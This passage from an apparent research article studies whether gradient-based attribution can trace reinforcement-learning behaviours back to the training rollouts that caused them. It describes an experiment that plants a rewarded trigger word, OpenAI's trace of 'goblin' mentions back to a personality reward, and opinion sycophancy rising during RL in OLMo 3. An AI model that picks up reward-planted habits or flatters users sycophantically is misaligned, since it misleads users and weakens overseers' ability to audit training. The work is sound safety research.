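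A version of the one-round approach found none of the rewarded rollouts because it covered only the end of training, long after the bonus had stopped.

### Fluency and unstable results

Nautiyal next computed a separate gradient for each rollout. The training logs did not contain the original texts, so the test used new answers from the checkpoint at step 100. By then, 82–93% of the answers contained "QZXBT", so the model gave a low probability to answers without it. Ranking answers by fluency (average log-probability per token) therefore identified those with the trigger word at least as well as any gradient method did.

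The next table shows the results after correcting for fluency. Each figure is the probability that a method ranks an answer with the trigger word above one without it from the same group, with a 95% confidence interval. Ranking at random would give 0.5.

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient direction | 0.486 (0.415–0.570) | 0.624 (0.548–0.700) | 0.629 (0.573–0.688) |
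| Gradient size | 0.726 (0.655–0.787) | 0.524 (0.428–0.615) | 0.737 (0.684–0.789) |

Direction appears to work on seeds 1 and 2, and size on seeds 0 and 2. Before the experiment, Nautiyal had defined success as direction clearly beating both chance and size, and no seed met that standard. When the same seed 1 checkpoint generated a new set of answers, the result for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is not clearly different from chance. The confidence intervals do not account for variation between sets of answers, so a researcher with only the first set would have reported a success.

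### A signal in single tokens

On all three seeds, Nautiyal found that the gradient for the trigger word alone was more similar to a target built from places where the model had used the word in its answers than to one built from an artificial answer that began with the word. The cosine similarities were 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295 for the first target, and −0.027, 0.002 and −0.111 for the second.

The signal is probably hard to see in the gradient of a whole answer because the trigger makes up only a few of the answer's tokens. Scoring individual tokens or passages may therefore work better than scoring whole rollouts. But gradients for producing the same word in similar contexts should be somewhat similar anyway, and the test did not use the signal to find the responsible rollouts.

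Nautiyal turned the findings into a checklist for evaluating attribution in reinforcement learning:

- Include a ranking by gradient size alone, which the attribution method must beat.
- Work out the chance score and the best possible score before deciding what counts as success.
- Check that the compressed gradients cover the parameters involved in the behavior. An early version of BehaviorTrace kept only the first 65,536 parameters, which excluded the trigger word entirely.
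- Build the target from answers in which the behavior actually occurs.
- Compare the method with a fluency ranking and correct for fluency.
- Repeat the test with several training seeds and several sets of generated answers.

*Bergson* (2026) describes using a judge model's grades to build the target for behaviors that no single word identifies, much as Paulo and colleagues did for misaligned answers.

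### Goblins in GPT-5

BehaviorTrace covers one small model, one algorithm and one planted word. Per-rollout scores come from a single checkpoint, and only cosine similarity received the fluency correction. The problem with gradient size may differ in PPO, which does not compare rollouts within a group. The experiment is strong evidence that a convincing score can be wrong, but it doesn't show that attribution must fail in large runs.

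OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the best public account of a trace in a large training run, and the trace used no gradient scores. OpenAI investigated why its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI then compared rollouts that contained the creature words with rollouts on the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality was higher for the rollouts with those words.

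The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy personality, and the company found many creature words in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. It describes a feedback loop in which the reward makes the words more common in rollouts, and later SFT on such rollouts reinforces them. A reward used to train one model can therefore affect the behavior of the next.

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but did not report a retraining experiment that separates the two effects. The search was also unusually easy because the behavior had distinctive keywords. Sycophancy has no such keywords and may be spread across many rollouts.

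As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full test of the chain for a safety behavior, which would involve removing the top-ranked preference pairs, retraining the reward model and repeating reinforcement learning with new rollouts. For OLMo 3, whose opinion sycophancy rose by 11.7 points during reinforcement learning, a simpler first test would remove a larger part of the data. Researchers could repeat the stage with new rollouts but without the chat prompts that a judge model scores, then compare the result with removing the same number of random prompts.
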